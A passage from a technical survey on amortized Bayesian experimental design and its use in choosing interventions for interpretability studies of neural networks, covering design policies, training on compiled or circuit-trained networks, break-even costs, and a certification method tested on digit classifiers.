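With L = 1,023 and four surviving hypotheses, the score is log₂(1,024/4) = 8 bits. If only the true hypothesis survives, the score reaches its maximum of 10 bits. So when answers are exact, the policy is trained to eliminate as many of the sampled hypotheses as possible. Generalized binary search has the same goal, but the policy can plan several steps ahead.

Foster and colleagues' proof that sPCE approaches the true total doesn't quite cover this case. It assumes that the ratio p(h|θ,π)/p(h|π) stays above some positive number, whereas the ratio is zero for every hypothesis that the record eliminates. But one step of the proof still works, and it shows that the gap is at most

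(1/(L + 1)) × E[p(h|θ₀,π)/p(h|π) − 1]

With exact answers, p(h|θ₀,π) is 1. The expectation of 1/p(h|π) is the sum of p(h|π) × 1/p(h|π) over all possible records. Each term is 1, so the sum is M, the number of records the campaign can produce, and the gap is at most (M − 1)/(L + 1) nats.

Three yes-or-no experiments can produce at most 8 records, so with L = 1,023 the gap is less than 0.01 nats. Ten experiments can produce 1,024 records. If these are all equally probable, the campaign yields 10 bits of information and the average score is about 9.2 bits. With twenty experiments and a million equally probable records, the campaign yields 20 bits, but the score still can't exceed 10. The upper bound isn't useful here, because there is always some chance that the record rules out every contrastive hypothesis, which makes the bound's denominator zero and its average infinite.

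With a list of, say, 500 equally likely hypotheses, sampling is unnecessary because we can check every hypothesis against the record. The exact information gain is then log(500/S), where S is now the number of hypotheses on the list that match the record.

Exact continuous readouts are less useful for training because one measurement identifies the true hypothesis whatever the design, as in the earlier example with eight hypotheses. Every policy already has the maximum score, so training can't improve it. The experimenter again has to include a discrepancy term or round the readout.

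### Why training gets stuck

DAD adjusts the policy by following the gradient of the score, but with exact discrete answers the gradient is zero. As an example, suppose the experimenter multiplies the output of one attention head by a number ξ between 0 and 1 and observes whether the right name still wins. Each hypothesis θ is a critical level, also between 0 and 1, and predicts that the right name wins if ξ is above θ. If all levels are equally likely, the right name wins with probability ξ, so

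EIG(ξ) = −ξ log₂ ξ − (1 − ξ) log₂(1 − ξ)

This curve is smooth and peaks at 0.5. At ξ = 0.2, its slope is 2 bits per unit of ξ, so the gradient should move the policy toward a larger ξ.

In training, however, the computer differentiates the score of one simulated campaign at a time. That score depends on a whole number, S. Moving ξ from 0.2 to 0.20001 leaves S unchanged unless one of the sampled levels lies between the two values. The score therefore changes only in jumps, and its derivative is zero almost everywhere. Averaging the derivatives over a million campaigns still gives zero.

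Foster and colleagues also use the score function estimator, or REINFORCE, to estimate the gradient when outcomes are discrete. It multiplies the score by the rate at which the log probability of the outcomes changes with the policy's weights. This worked for the questions about money because a small change in the offer slightly changes the probability that a person accepts it. With exact answers, the outcomes have probability 1 before and after a small change in the design, so this estimate is zero as well.

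### Reinforcement learning

The policy can supply the randomness that the outcomes lack. It can assign a probability to each design and sample one, instead of returning a single design directly. Reinforcement learning then raises the probability of designs that led to high scores. It doesn't need to differentiate the outcome or the design, so it also works for discrete choices such as which head to remove.

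In the earlier example of three heads, any of which may be necessary for a behaviour, removing one head is worth 1 bit and removing all three is worth 0.54 bits. If the policy removes one head with probability p and all three otherwise, its average score for a single experiment is p + 0.54(1 − p). This score rises with p at a rate of 0.46 bits, so training will increase p until the policy always removes one head.

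In longer campaigns it helps to know which experiment earned the reward. Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, describe how Blau and colleagues split sPCE into a reward for each step in 2022. When answers are exact, their reward for experiment t becomes

rₜ = log(Sₜ₋₁/Sₜ)

where Sₜ is the number of hypotheses that survive the first t experiments. If a campaign reduces 1,024 hypotheses to 512, then 128, then 4, the rewards are 1, 2 and 5 bits, and they add up to the total of 8.

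These rewards depend heavily on luck. Removing all three heads earns 3 bits if the behaviour survives, which happens one time in eight, and 0.19 bits otherwise. Removing one head always earns 1 bit. If a policy tries each design once, the worse design may therefore earn three times as much. Kriz and colleagues avoid this by rewarding the expected information gain instead of the realized gain, averaging over the remaining hypotheses and their possible outcomes. Removing all three heads would then earn 0.54 bits every time. This method requires a hypothesis list short enough to go through at every step.

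The alternative to reinforcement learning is to smooth the likelihood. In the example with critical levels, one could pretend that the right name wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(ξ − θ)/τ))

where τ sets the width of the transition from losing to winning. The score then has a gradient, and DAD works as usual. If τ is very small, however, almost all of the gradient comes from the few hypotheses with critical levels close to ξ, so the estimate is erratic. With a τ of 0.0005, only about four of 1,023 sampled levels lie within 0.002 of ξ. A large τ trains the policy for the wrong problem. In the simulations, a repeated experiment can give a different answer, so the policy may learn to repeat experiments near the critical level to average out noise. The real network would give the same answer each time. One could start with a large τ and reduce it during training, or forbid repeats.

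### When there is no likelihood to calculate

DAD needs a formula for the likelihood, and it assumes that outcomes are independent once the hypothesis is known. A discrepancy that many queries share breaks this assumption. *Implicit Deep Adaptive Design* (Ivanova, Foster and colleagues, 2021) removes both requirements with a method called iDAD, which trains a neural critic alongside the policy. The critic works like those described earlier, but scores a hypothesis against the complete record of a campaign instead of a single outcome, so there is no need to train a separate critic for each step.

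For a network study, the simulator could draw one shared discrepancy at the start of each simulated campaign and add it to every prediction. Training would then reward the policy for varying the interventions, since more runs of the same kind would have little value.

With the best possible critic, the InfoNCE bound equals sPCE exactly and has the same ceiling. A real critic falls somewhat short of that. *JADAI* (Bracher, Kühmichel and colleagues, 2026) compiles published results for the problem with two hidden sources. With 10 measurements, iDAD scored 7.75 nats and DAD 7.97, and with 20 they scored 10.08 and 10.42. So in this problem, working without the likelihood loses about 3% of the information.

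iDAD still can't train on exact yes-or-no answers, because it requires differentiable samples. As in Kleinegesse and Gutmann's method, the gradient has to pass from the critic through the simulated outcome to the design, and here it continues to the policy. That rules out choices between two heads or two words. The best critic would also have to score every eliminated hypothesis at minus infinity, which a neural network can only approximate.

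Reinforcement learning does not need differentiable samples, and it has done well even on problems where gradients exist. The table shows sPCE scores, compiled by Bracher and colleagues, for two common test problems. In the basket problem, a simulated person compares two baskets of three goods and rates how much better one is than the other, and the goal is to learn the person's preferences. RL-BOED is Blau and colleagues' reinforcement-learning method. ALINE and JADAI train the policy together with a network that estimates the posterior.

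| Method | Two sources, 30 measurements (nats) | Baskets, 10 questions (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Random designs | 8.30 | 9.05 |
| DAD | 10.97 | 10.77 |
| RL-BOED | 11.73 | 14.60 |
| ALINE | not reported | 14.37 |
| JADAI | 12.82 | 14.76 |
| Ceiling, log(L + 1) | 13.8 | 16.1 |

DAD does barely better than random designs on the baskets. Most pairs of baskets are uninformative because they are either nearly the same or so different that the rating is at one end of its scale, where a small change in the baskets hardly affects the rating. The gradient is probably close to zero there, as it is with exact answers. But this can't be the whole explanation, since JADAI also uses gradients and has the highest score in the table.

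The small differences among the last three methods don't mean much. *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 13.37 nats for ALINE on the same problem, a full nat lower than the figure in the table, and 14.34 for RL-BOED. The highest scores for the two sources are also close enough to the ceiling that sPCE may understate the differences between methods.

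### Training the policy and the posterior together

A policy chooses experiments, but somebody still has to work out what the results imply. ALINE, by Huang and colleagues, does both. One part of the network selects a design from a list of candidates, and another estimates the posterior q(θ|h). The reward for an experiment is the increase in log q for the true hypothesis:

rₜ = log q(θ₀|hₜ) − log q(θ₀|hₜ₋₁)

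These rewards add up to the final log q minus its starting value. If θ comes from a finite list, this is the classifier approach described earlier, extended to whole campaigns. With exact answers and equally likely hypotheses, the ideal q gives each survivor a probability of 1/S, so the reward is again log(Sₜ₋₁/Sₜ). S now counts survivors on the whole list instead of among L samples, so the ceiling log(L + 1) disappears. ALINE can also choose directly from a list of knockouts, so it would suit network interventions better than DAD or iDAD, but its results come from simulations of other systems. With one hidden source and 30 measurements, it scored 8.91 nats, versus 7.70 for RL-BOED and 7.33 for DAD.

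JADAI jointly trains a policy, a network that summarizes the record, and a posterior network, using the gradient of the posterior's error after every experiment. Its posterior is a diffusion model, which generates samples by gradually removing noise and can represent complicated distributions. JADAI isn't always better than DAD: with only 10 measurements of the two sources, it scored at most 6.74 nats, compared with DAD's 7.97.

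In one of JADAI's tests, the hypothesis is an image of a handwritten digit, and each of six experiments reveals a small patch of it at a location the policy chooses. There is no measurement noise, so the image and the location determine the outcome. Bracher and colleagues measured how similar the reconstructed image was to the original, with 1 meaning identical. The trained policy scored 0.968, compared with 0.478 for random locations and 0.826 for CoDiff, an earlier method. The policy first chose locations that distinguish one digit from another, and later chose locations that show details of the shape.

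This is the closest these methods have come to the situation of a deterministic network. Training worked without noise in the outcomes, probably because the diffusion model's error stays finite when the answer is certain, whereas a log density can grow without limit. But an exact measurement can reveal more than the experimenter intended. Here it contained usable traces of the image outside the patch, and adding a little noise hid them. With noise of 0.01 the score was still 0.960, so the policy didn't depend much on those traces. The test doesn't show how well the method would work on discrete interventions, because JADAI too has to differentiate through its simulator.

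### Changing the plan after training

A trained policy reflects the prior, simulator and campaign length used in training. If an early result is very surprising, the record may be unlike any the policy was trained on. Step-DAD, by Hedman and colleagues (2025), continues to train the policy during the campaign, using the results so far. As Zhao and colleagues point out, this requires gradient updates and access to the simulator between experiments, which rules it out when a person is waiting for the next question. This objection has little force in interpretability research, where the experiments are run on a neural network rather than a person.

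The experimenter may also have to stay within a limit that the policy wasn't trained to respect. *Constrained Bayesian Experimental Design via Online Planning* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combines a trained policy with planning at each step. Its method, COPEx, starts from the policy's designs, simulates possible outcomes and follow-up experiments as a branching tree, and adjusts all the designs in the tree together to stay within the limit. In one test, a simulated person compared baskets as before, but changing the baskets from one question to the next used up a budget. With a budget of 100 units, COPEx gained 7.03 nats when it planned one step beyond the next question and 5.26 without looking ahead, while RL-BOED gained 4.93 and ALINE 4.46. Looking three steps ahead gave only 6.36, perhaps because errors in the estimated posterior add up along the branches, though the uncertainty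 ranges of the two lookahead results overlap.

For a network study, the budget might be a number of forward passes. A knockout averaged over many sentences might use 1,000, while a test on a single sentence would use one. COPEx adjusts designs by following gradients, so it would need a different search method to choose between attention heads. But someone with a short list of hypotheses and exact answers could calculate the posterior at every branch, so errors from approximating the posterior wouldn't accumulate.

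Zhao and colleagues' method, IMBUE, can use information that becomes available after training. It accepts a new prior or records from earlier experiments as extra inputs. A filter compares each extra input with the results so far and discards it if the two don't seem to agree. In the basket problem, IMBUE scored 13.46 nats without extra information, 13.93 with records from five people who had similar preferences, and 13.14 with records from five unrelated people. Simply adding the unrelated records to ALINE's own record lowered ALINE's score from 13.37 to 10.16.

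Helpful records provide only a modest benefit, since RL-BOED scored 14.34 in the same comparison without any records from other people. The filter also contributes little, since a version of IMBUE without it scored 13.99 with similar people and 12.97 with unrelated ones. Most of the robustness seems to come from training on both good and bad information. In principle, an interpretability researcher could supply knockout results from one model when studying a related one, and training should then include pairs of models that work differently.

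### Language models as policies

All these policies choose from a predefined space of designs. Kriz and colleagues instead train a language model, which can propose any experiment it can put into words. The model plays Twenty Questions, reasoning in text before each question, and they reward it for questions with a high EIG. To calculate the reward, they fix a list of possible solutions to the game and give them equal prior probabilities. A larger language model then estimates the probabilities of "yes" and "no" for each solution.

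The probabilities deliberately come from a source other than the model being trained, because a model that supplied its own hypotheses might omit those it has difficulty generating. Kriz and colleagues found that training improved the model's questions, including in categories it hadn't seen, and that the improvement carried over to Medi-Q, a test in which a model questions a patient. Rewarding the information a question was expected to yield also worked better than rewarding the information it actually yielded.

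In a network study, the language model might describe a proposed knockout or pair of sentences in words, and a program would calculate what each hypothesis predicts. If those predictions are exact, the reward is the entropy of the split among the remaining hypotheses, and no second language model is needed. But the reward covers only hypotheses on the list. In the example with backup heads, an experimenter who hadn't thought of backups stopped too early, and a language model trained on the same list would learn to do the same.

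### Policies for causal systems

The policies most similar to one for network internals choose interventions on causal systems. In *Amortized Active Causal Induction with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Annadani and colleagues (2024) trained a policy to discover which variables in a system affect which others. The policy is a transformer that takes in the data collected so far and chooses the next intervention. Its reward depends on how close an estimated causal graph is to the true one, so the method needs no likelihood. They tested the policy on synthetic systems and on a simulator of gene activity in single cells, and found that it also worked on systems with more variables than those in training.

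Researchers often want to know only one thing about a system, such as how strongly one variable affects another. *Goal-Oriented Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design for Causal Learning* (2025) presents GO-CBED, which trains a policy to gain information about a quantity the user specifies, along with a network that estimates that quantity's posterior. In a language model, the equivalent would be estimating the population effect of one edge without working out the rest of the circuit.

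Both methods assume noise. In their synthetic systems, each variable is a function of its causes plus its own random term, and the gene simulator is also random, so repeating an intervention gives new information. A neural network's equations have the same structure but no random terms, so repeating a knockout is informative only on new sentences. Training on noisy systems would give a policy no incentive to avoid repeating a knockout on the same sentence.

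The unknowns also differ. Nobody knows in advance which genes in a cell affect which others, whereas GPT-2's architecture already shows which components can read from which. The unknowns in GPT-2 are what the components compute and which connections matter for a task. We could reuse the transformer and reinforcement learning from these methods to build a policy for network internals, but it would need simulated systems with known wiring, no internal noise and hypotheses about what each part does.

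## What would a policy for network experiments be trained on, and when would it pay?

A design policy learns from simulated campaigns, and its reward depends on how close each campaign came to identifying the true hypothesis. That reward can't be computed for GPT-2 small, because nobody knows its full mechanism. Training therefore requires systems with known mechanisms, and many of them, because a policy trained on only a few could memorize the answers.

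### Networks compiled from programs

One way to know a network's mechanism is to write it as a program and compile the program into weights. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that does this for transformers, using short programs in RASP, a language whose operations match what transformer layers can do. Operations on a single position become MLP layers, which process each position separately, and operations that move information between positions become attention heads. The compiler builds a block of weights for each operation, assigns the blocks to layers, and gives each variable its own dimensions in the residual stream.

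One of their programs computes what fraction of the text so far is the letter x. An MLP layer marks each position 1 if it holds an x and 0 otherwise, and an attention head averages the marks up to each position. For the input "xacx", the output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Anyone who has read the program can predict the result of an intervention. Overwriting the first mark with 0 changes the output to 0, 0, 0, 1/4, while overwriting the attention head's output at the first position changes only the first number.

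Compiled networks don't look much like trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and no two variables share a dimension. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by training a matrix that compresses the residual stream. The x-counting network still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14. A number-sorting network also kept nearly perfect accuracy, but it now stored each number's target position in a different format, so the program no longer described it exactly.

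A design policy receives only designs and outcomes, so the strange weights may not matter much, but the network's responses to interventions do. A program normally computes each quantity once, so removing the component that computes it breaks the behaviour, with no backup to take over. A policy trained on such networks would treat a head as unimportant whenever removing it had no effect, which would be a mistake for the Name Movers, which have backups. Programs can include backups, but the programmer has to think of adding them.

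Published collections of programs are small. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) mentions one with 121 programs and one with 86. Writing them by hand is slow, so *TracrBench* gets language models to do it. Random generation is much faster. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, produced about 533,000 programs of 5 to 12 lines. When they checked 10,000 of these, about 60% gave the same outputs as some other program on 1,000 test inputs, though only about 5% were exact duplicates. For a design policy this overlap could be useful, because if two programs reach the same outputs by different steps, only an intervention can tell them apart. (Some pairs may compile to identical weights, and then nothing can.)

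### Networks trained to contain a circuit

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) trains a randomly initialized network until it contains a chosen circuit.

1. Assign each step of a program to a component of the network.
2. Run the program on one input, but replace the value of one step with its value from a second input. Do the same to the matching component in the network.
3. Adjust the weights so that the two outputs agree.
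4. Swap the activations of components that have no assigned step, and penalize any change in the output.
5. Train on the correct answers without any intervention, so that the network still does the task.

Step 4 is their addition to an earlier method. Without it, the assigned components passed every test, but other components also affected the output.

Of InterpBench's 86 networks, 85 implement RASP programs and one implements a simplified version of the Mary-and-John circuit. To test how realistic the networks were, Gupta and colleagues ran ACDC on them, ablated the components it rejected, and measured the remaining accuracy. The results from InterpBench correlated more closely than those from compiled networks with the results from ordinarily trained networks. This test measures realism in how networks respond to interventions, which is the kind a policy needs.

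But the match isn't perfect. The networks had unusually small gradients, which may be why edge attribution patching did badly on them. Setting components outside the circuit to zero also changed the output, so either the circuits aren't entirely correct or, as many researchers believe, zero ablation is unreliable. The networks are also tiny (the Mary-and-John one has 6 layers of 4 heads), and each does only one task. Step 3 also discourages backups, since a backup that restored the original answer after a swap would make the network's output differ from the program's.

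Training usually took between one and eight hours per network on a single graphics processor, so a thousand more could take 8,000 hours. The existing 86 would probably be more useful for testing a policy than for training one. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) use a network of this type similarly in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. They know the network's circuit, so they can check which edges a method gets right, whereas with ordinary language models they can only measure how well the method's circuit reproduces the model's behaviour.

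### Small networks with known solutions

A network that learns a simple task by ordinary training is realistic, but somebody has to work out its mechanism afterwards. Lindner and colleagues cite a study of modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) in which Nanda and colleagues replaced parts of a trained transformer with their own idealized versions. Performance sometimes improved, which is strong evidence that they had understood those parts. Such work is laborious, though, and even careful accounts can be incomplete. Lindner and colleagues give the example of induction heads, which continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. The original explanation of these heads needed changes even for small networks.

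It may be possible to automate some of this. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) rewrite a trained transformer as a RASP program, then use interventions to find a small part of it that is sufficient for the task. They often recovered simple programs from small networks that generalized to longer inputs. A policy could be trained on networks labelled this way, but it would also learn any mistakes in the labels.

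Another option is to choose training data that forces a mechanism on the network, as Makou and colleagues did with their two rules. The experimenter then knows which rule the network follows, but knows less about how each component contributes.

### Hypotheses run as programs

The simplest option is to train the policy on hypotheses drawn from the prior, as in Deep Adaptive Design. A program, rather than a network, calculates what each hypothesis predicts. This gives an unlimited supply of systems to train on, all with known mechanisms, and if the hypotheses are simple rules about which heads are necessary, each prediction takes microseconds.

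Unlike a trained network, these systems behave exactly as some hypothesis predicts. Adding a random discrepancy, with a size and correlation estimated from held-out interventions on real networks, would reduce this difference. It wouldn't help with mechanisms missing from the list, as backup heads were in the earlier example.

A reasonable plan would be to train the policy mostly on hypotheses run as programs, including many with backups, then test it on InterpBench before using it on an ordinary network.

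### Does this kind of training transfer?

The closest evidence comes from attempts to train one network to infer another network's mechanism from its weights. Thurnherr and Riesen trained a decompiler on their random programs, and 73% of the programs it wrote for new compiled networks were functionally equivalent to the originals. They didn't test it on trained networks, and they warn that those have very different weights. The decompiler was also about a thousand times larger than the networks it could decompile.

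Baker (2023), in the master's thesis *Inverse Tracr*, tried more realistic networks. Baker trained separate readers for compiled networks, compressed networks, and networks trained from scratch to imitate a compiled network layer by layer. The readers predicted 73%, 66% and 60% of program tokens correctly, respectively, but the reader for compressed networks got only 0.3% of whole programs right, and the reader for trained networks got 0.0%. Each reader was tested on the same kind of network it was trained on, so the results show that trained networks are harder to read, but not whether a reader trained on one kind of network would work on another. The readers for compressed and trained networks also had less varied training data, because each of these networks took minutes to make. Baker's 150,000 compressed networks used about 20,000 hours of processor time.

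*Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* (Atkinson, 2024) tested a change of distribution. Each of 60,000 image classifiers learned to recognize one kind of object, and a reader correctly named the object from the weights 71% of the time. For classifiers that recognized two kinds of object, the reader's top ten guesses included both only 8% of the time. Atkinson also shuffled the neurons in a way that should have destroyed a classifier's behaviour but kept its weight statistics similar. The reader still did much better than chance when one layer was shuffled, so it was relying partly on those statistics.

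A design policy couldn't use this shortcut, because it has no access to the weights, but it might learn others. For example, an irrelevant component in a compiled network has an effect of exactly zero, and a policy could come to depend on that. Nobody seems to have tested whether a design policy trained on networks with known mechanisms works on ordinary networks.

### A policy trained inside GPT-2

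There appears to be no published policy that chooses interventions inside a network for their information gain, although a short search could easily have missed one. The closest work is *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026), which used reinforcement learning to train a policy that finds circuits in GPT-2 small.

The policy starts with the 3,000 edges that a gradient method ranks highest. At each step it removes up to 30 edges, or all the remaining edges out of one component, and then sees how faithful the remaining circuit is. Faithfulness f is 1 if the circuit's predictions match the full network's and 0 if they are no better than with every edge cut. The reward is the change in

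(1 − k/3,000) − 5 × max(0, target − f)

where k is the number of edges left. Removing 30 edges therefore earns 0.01 if f stays at or above the target, but pushing f below the target by 0.01 costs 0.05.

This reward can be calculated without knowing the true mechanism, so the policy can train on GPT-2 itself. But it rewards the policy for finding small, faithful circuits, not for telling hypotheses apart, and different circuits can be equally faithful.

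Khadka trained the policy on 12 behaviours, including variants of the Mary-and-John task, and it transferred fairly well to the 7 others used for testing. On a simple syllogism task, the frozen policy found a circuit of 1,175 edges with a faithfulness of 0.83. After brief extra training on that task, it found one of 290 edges with a faithfulness of 0.92. Policies trained from scratch on the new behaviours, for more than twice as long as the extra training, kept 1.3 to 3.3 times as many edges.

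Transfer between behaviours in one network is easier than transfer between networks. The policy didn't save computation overall. Training took about 600,000 forward passes, and each use takes about 2,500. ACDC, which starts afresh for each behaviour, took 8,300 on average over ten behaviours, so the policy would have to find circuits for about 100 behaviours before it saved computation. The extra training on a new behaviour takes 40,000 passes, and with that included the policy never saves computation. ACDC's circuits were also smaller for nine of the ten behaviours. Khadka acknowledges this and claims only that circuit discovery is learnable and transferable.

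### When would a policy break even?

Suppose a researcher is choosing among 200 interventions and has 100 hypotheses and 50 inputs. (These numbers and the training cost below are invented.) Scoring every intervention takes

200 × 100 × 50 = 1 million predictions

If the researcher repeats this before each of 20 experiments, a campaign takes 20 million predictions. A policy that takes a billion predictions to train, and almost none to use, breaks even after 50 campaigns.

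But the researcher doesn't need to repeat the predictions. If a hypothesis makes a definite prediction for a given sentence and intervention, that prediction stays the same throughout the campaign. The researcher can store all one million predictions in about 4 megabytes and update only the probabilities of the hypotheses after each experiment. A campaign then takes one million predictions, and the policy saves computation only after 1,000 campaigns.

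If each prediction requires a forward pass, as with a runnable circuit, then at a hundred passes a second the stored table takes less than three hours to compute, while training the policy takes 116 days. Using the policy also takes some computation, because interpreting 20 experiments requires every hypothesis's predictions for them. This adds 100,000 predictions per campaign unless a trained network supplies the posterior, and moves the break-even point to about 1,100 campaigns.

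Storage could also speed up training. If every practice campaign uses the same hypotheses and inputs, the policy can learn from the same table of a million numbers. But with that table, scoring all 200 interventions directly takes a fraction of a second, so the policy would save hardly any time.

In this example, the researcher has little reason to choose among experiments. Running all 200 interventions on all 50 inputs takes 10,000 forward passes, or 100 seconds. Running only the best 20 interventions takes 1,000 passes, which saves 9,000, but the predictions used to choose them take a million.

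### Where amortization still pays

A policy could be useful when there are too many designs to score them all. Replacing the 200 interventions with all 67 million subsets of the 26-head circuit would increase the table to about 335 billion predictions, which would take 106 years. A policy can propose a subset without scoring the others. It can also propose a continuous value, such as how much of a vector to add to the residual stream. It would still have to beat simpler methods, such as scoring a few thousand random subsets or building a subset one head at a time, as Wang and colleagues did.

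There may also be too many hypotheses to store predictions for all of them. If each of the 26 heads could be necessary, a backup or irrelevant, there are 3²⁶ combinations, or about 2.5 trillion. A policy can train on a sample of these, but the researcher would then also need a trained network to estimate the posterior, as in ALINE.

Planning ahead is another possible reason to train a policy, even when the list of interventions is short. With 200 interventions and yes-or-no outcomes, looking two steps ahead means considering 80,000 combinations of first intervention, outcome and second intervention. Three steps make 32 million and four make 12.8 billion. Each combination requires only arithmetic on stored predictions, but the total becomes large, and with a policy this computation happens during training. How much planning ahead helps depends on the problem. In the example with three heads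 that may each be necessary, looking one step ahead was already optimal.

Finally, a researcher may want to study many similar networks, such as 1,000 checkpoints saved while a model was training. If the hypotheses are circuits that run inside the network, their predictions depend on its weights, so each checkpoint needs a new table of a million predictions. Computing the thousand tables takes as much computation as training the policy. Neighbouring checkpoints are also likely to respond to interventions in similar ways, so a policy should transfer between them much more easily than from compiled programs to GPT-2. But if the hypotheses are stand-alone rules such as "heads A and B are necessary", their predictions are the same for every checkpoint, so one table is enough for all of them and training the policy always takes more computation than it saves.

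## Has choosing interventions this way worked on actual networks?

An experimenter can choose interventions adaptively without training a policy by working out, before each experiment, what every remaining hypothesis predicts. Khanzadeh and colleagues tried this on small image classifiers in a September 2026 preprint.

### Testing where hypotheses disagree

Their method, interventional separation selection (ISS), requires a cost for each intervention and a maximum cost R, called the radius. It then repeats a loop:

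1. Find an intervention within the radius on which at least two remaining hypotheses predict different outcomes. If there are several, take the cheapest.
2. Run it on the network.
3. Discard every hypothesis that predicted a different outcome.
4. Stop when no intervention within the radius separates any two remaining hypotheses.

This resembles generalized binary search, except that it stops when the remaining hypotheses agree, even if many are left. It then certifies that every remaining hypothesis correctly predicts every intervention within the radius, including untested ones.

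If the true hypothesis is on the initial list, step 3 never discards it, because it predicts every outcome correctly. When the loop stops, the remaining hypotheses all agree with each other, including the true one, so they are all correct within the radius. This proof works however we choose among the separating interventions, and we can check the stopping condition without knowing which hypothesis is true. But if the true hypothesis isn't on the list, the loop can still stop, and the certificate may be false.

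Continuous outputs require two tolerances, ε and η. Two hypotheses disagree only if their predictions differ by more than ε, and the method discards a hypothesis only if its prediction misses the measured output by more than η. The certificate guarantees that the remaining hypotheses' predictions are within ε of the true hypothesis's. If 2η is less than ε and there are finitely many interventions, the loop must end. After each run, all remaining predictions for that intervention are within η of the measured output, so they differ from each other by at most 2η, and the same intervention can't separate those hypotheses again.

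Khanzadeh and colleagues set ε to 0.05 and η to 0.0001, both in units of probability, because their hypotheses could match the networks almost exactly. A circuit in GPT-2 small would need a larger allowance for error. If the best circuit's error in predicting the logit difference is as large as 0.2, η must be at least 0.2 and ε more than 0.4. The certificate would then guarantee only that predictions are within about 0.6 of the network's output, and only if the best circuit is equally accurate on untested interventions.

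### Three digits and their colours

Each image in the test contains three handwritten digits: a pointer, a left digit and a right digit. A pointer from 0 to 4 selects the left digit, and a pointer from 5 to 9 selects the right one. The network has to classify whether the selected digit is large (5 or more). Each digit also has a hue between 0 (green) and 1 (red).

A separate encoder processes each digit and ends in a single unit with a value between −1 and 1. The sign of the pointer's unit determines whether a router passes on the value of the left unit or the right unit. The experimenters therefore knew what each part was for, but they had to find out whether each unit responded to its digit's shape, its hue or some mixture of the two.

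Observing the network wasn't enough, because the auditor saw only images in which large digits were reddish and small ones greenish. Two networks can give the same outputs on all such images but different outputs when a digit is recoloured. An account based on observation alone would be the same for both, so it must be wrong about at least one of them by at least half the difference between their outputs. Khanzadeh and colleagues calculated that for some network consistent with the observations, the error in the output probability would average at least 0.16. They also trained ordinary image classifiers on 60,000 such images. The classifiers made no errors on new images of the same kind, but gave the wrong answer on 26% of images in which a single digit had been recoloured or swapped.

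The penalty for recolouring a digit equals the change in hue, and the penalty for swapping it for a digit of the other size is 1. In some runs the auditor could also make a "white-box intervention", which overwrites the value of the pointer's unit.

The audit covered 18 networks, with 10 images for each. Nine were trained in the ordinary way, with hue matching size 100%, 90% or 50% of the time. In six others, each unit was trained to respond to a known mixture of shape and hue. The last three contained a deliberate trap, described below.

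On the 15 networks without the trap, using only image edits and a radius of 0.5, ISS needed an average of 13.6 interventions, with a total cost of 4.0. Choosing at random among the separating interventions raised the cost to 5.3, and choosing at random among all interventions, with the same stopping rule, raised it to 33.9. Nearly all of the saving came from skipping interventions on which the hypotheses already agreed, and little came from choosing the lowest-cost intervention among the rest.

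The certificates were checked by running every permitted intervention on every network. For 96% of the images, the truth was among the hypotheses, and all 1,728 runs on those images ended with a correct certificate. The theorem guarantees this result, so getting it is good evidence that the software works. For the other 4% of images, 12% of the certificates issued were false. The auditor had limited each unit's possible values to the range seen in other people's handwriting, and some digits produced values outside that range. Someone using the method in practice wouldn't know which images these were.

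A radius of 0.5 also excludes every swap, so certificates at that radius cover only modest changes of colour. For the networks that relied on hue, the hypothesis that every unit responds to shape was wrong for only 6% of interventions within that radius. It was wrong for 32% within a radius of 1, where ISS needed 37.6 interventions on average.

In this test, the method probably saved no computation. Only about 212 interventions were permitted within a radius of 0.5, and running all of them would reveal everything the certificate guarantees, without assuming that the truth is among the candidates. A small classifier can process 212 images in one batch, probably in less than the 0.3 seconds that an average ISS run took. Selection would be more useful if each run took much more computation, such as an average over thousands of sentences in a large model, though the list of interventions would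 still have to be short enough to search.

### An error that every hypothesis shares

In the three trap networks, which Khanzadeh and colleagues call bypass networks, a second encoder processes the pointer digit and controls the router. The network does not use the value of the pointer's own unit. That unit and the second encoder both respond to the pointer's hue and agree on every observed image, so the recordings match what the hypotheses predict.

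With image edits alone, every certificate was correct, because some hypothesis on the list matched the networks' behaviour. When overwriting the pointer's unit was also allowed, 97% of the runs at radius 1 ended with a false certificate. Every hypothesis predicts that reversing the unit's sign makes the router switch to the other digit, but in a bypass network the router doesn't respond. ISS doesn't test this prediction, because it runs only interventions on which the hypotheses disagree.

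Maximizing expected information gain (EIG) would fail in the same way, as it did in the earlier example with three backup heads.

An error of this kind can also lead to false conclusions about other parts of the network. In one run on a simpler version of the task, ISS reversed the pointer's unit to study the left digit. The change had no effect, and the network kept using the right digit. ISS counted the unchanged answer as evidence about the left digit and certified a false account of how the network processes it. In those networks, the pointer's unit correctly indicated the pointer's size for 99% of the digits with mismatched colours, so anyone who examined only the unit's value would have concluded that the network used it.

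One safeguard is to run random interventions after the certificate and compare the outcomes with the survivors' predictions. Twenty such checks refuted 69% of the false certificates at radius 1. If every false certificate were wrong about the same fraction of interventions, that fraction would be about 6%, and catching 95% of the false certificates would take about 51 checks. The fraction probably varies, which would raise the number of checks needed.

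Choosing interventions at random from the start refuted the whole list of hypotheses in 97% of runs, because it doesn't avoid interventions on which the hypotheses agree. Its cost was 47 on the bypass networks, compared with 16 for ISS, and 969 on the other 15 networks, compared with 20 for ISS. Using ISS first and random checks afterwards therefore seems better than choosing every intervention at random.

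A more targeted check might need fewer runs. An experimenter could overwrite, at least once, each unit that has a role in the hypotheses, even when all the hypotheses predict the same result. For the bypass networks, overwriting the pointer's unit once would be enough, using an image whose left and right digits differ in size. Khanzadeh and colleagues did not try this check, and it would miss errors that appear only when several units change together.

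### Does the information criterion help?

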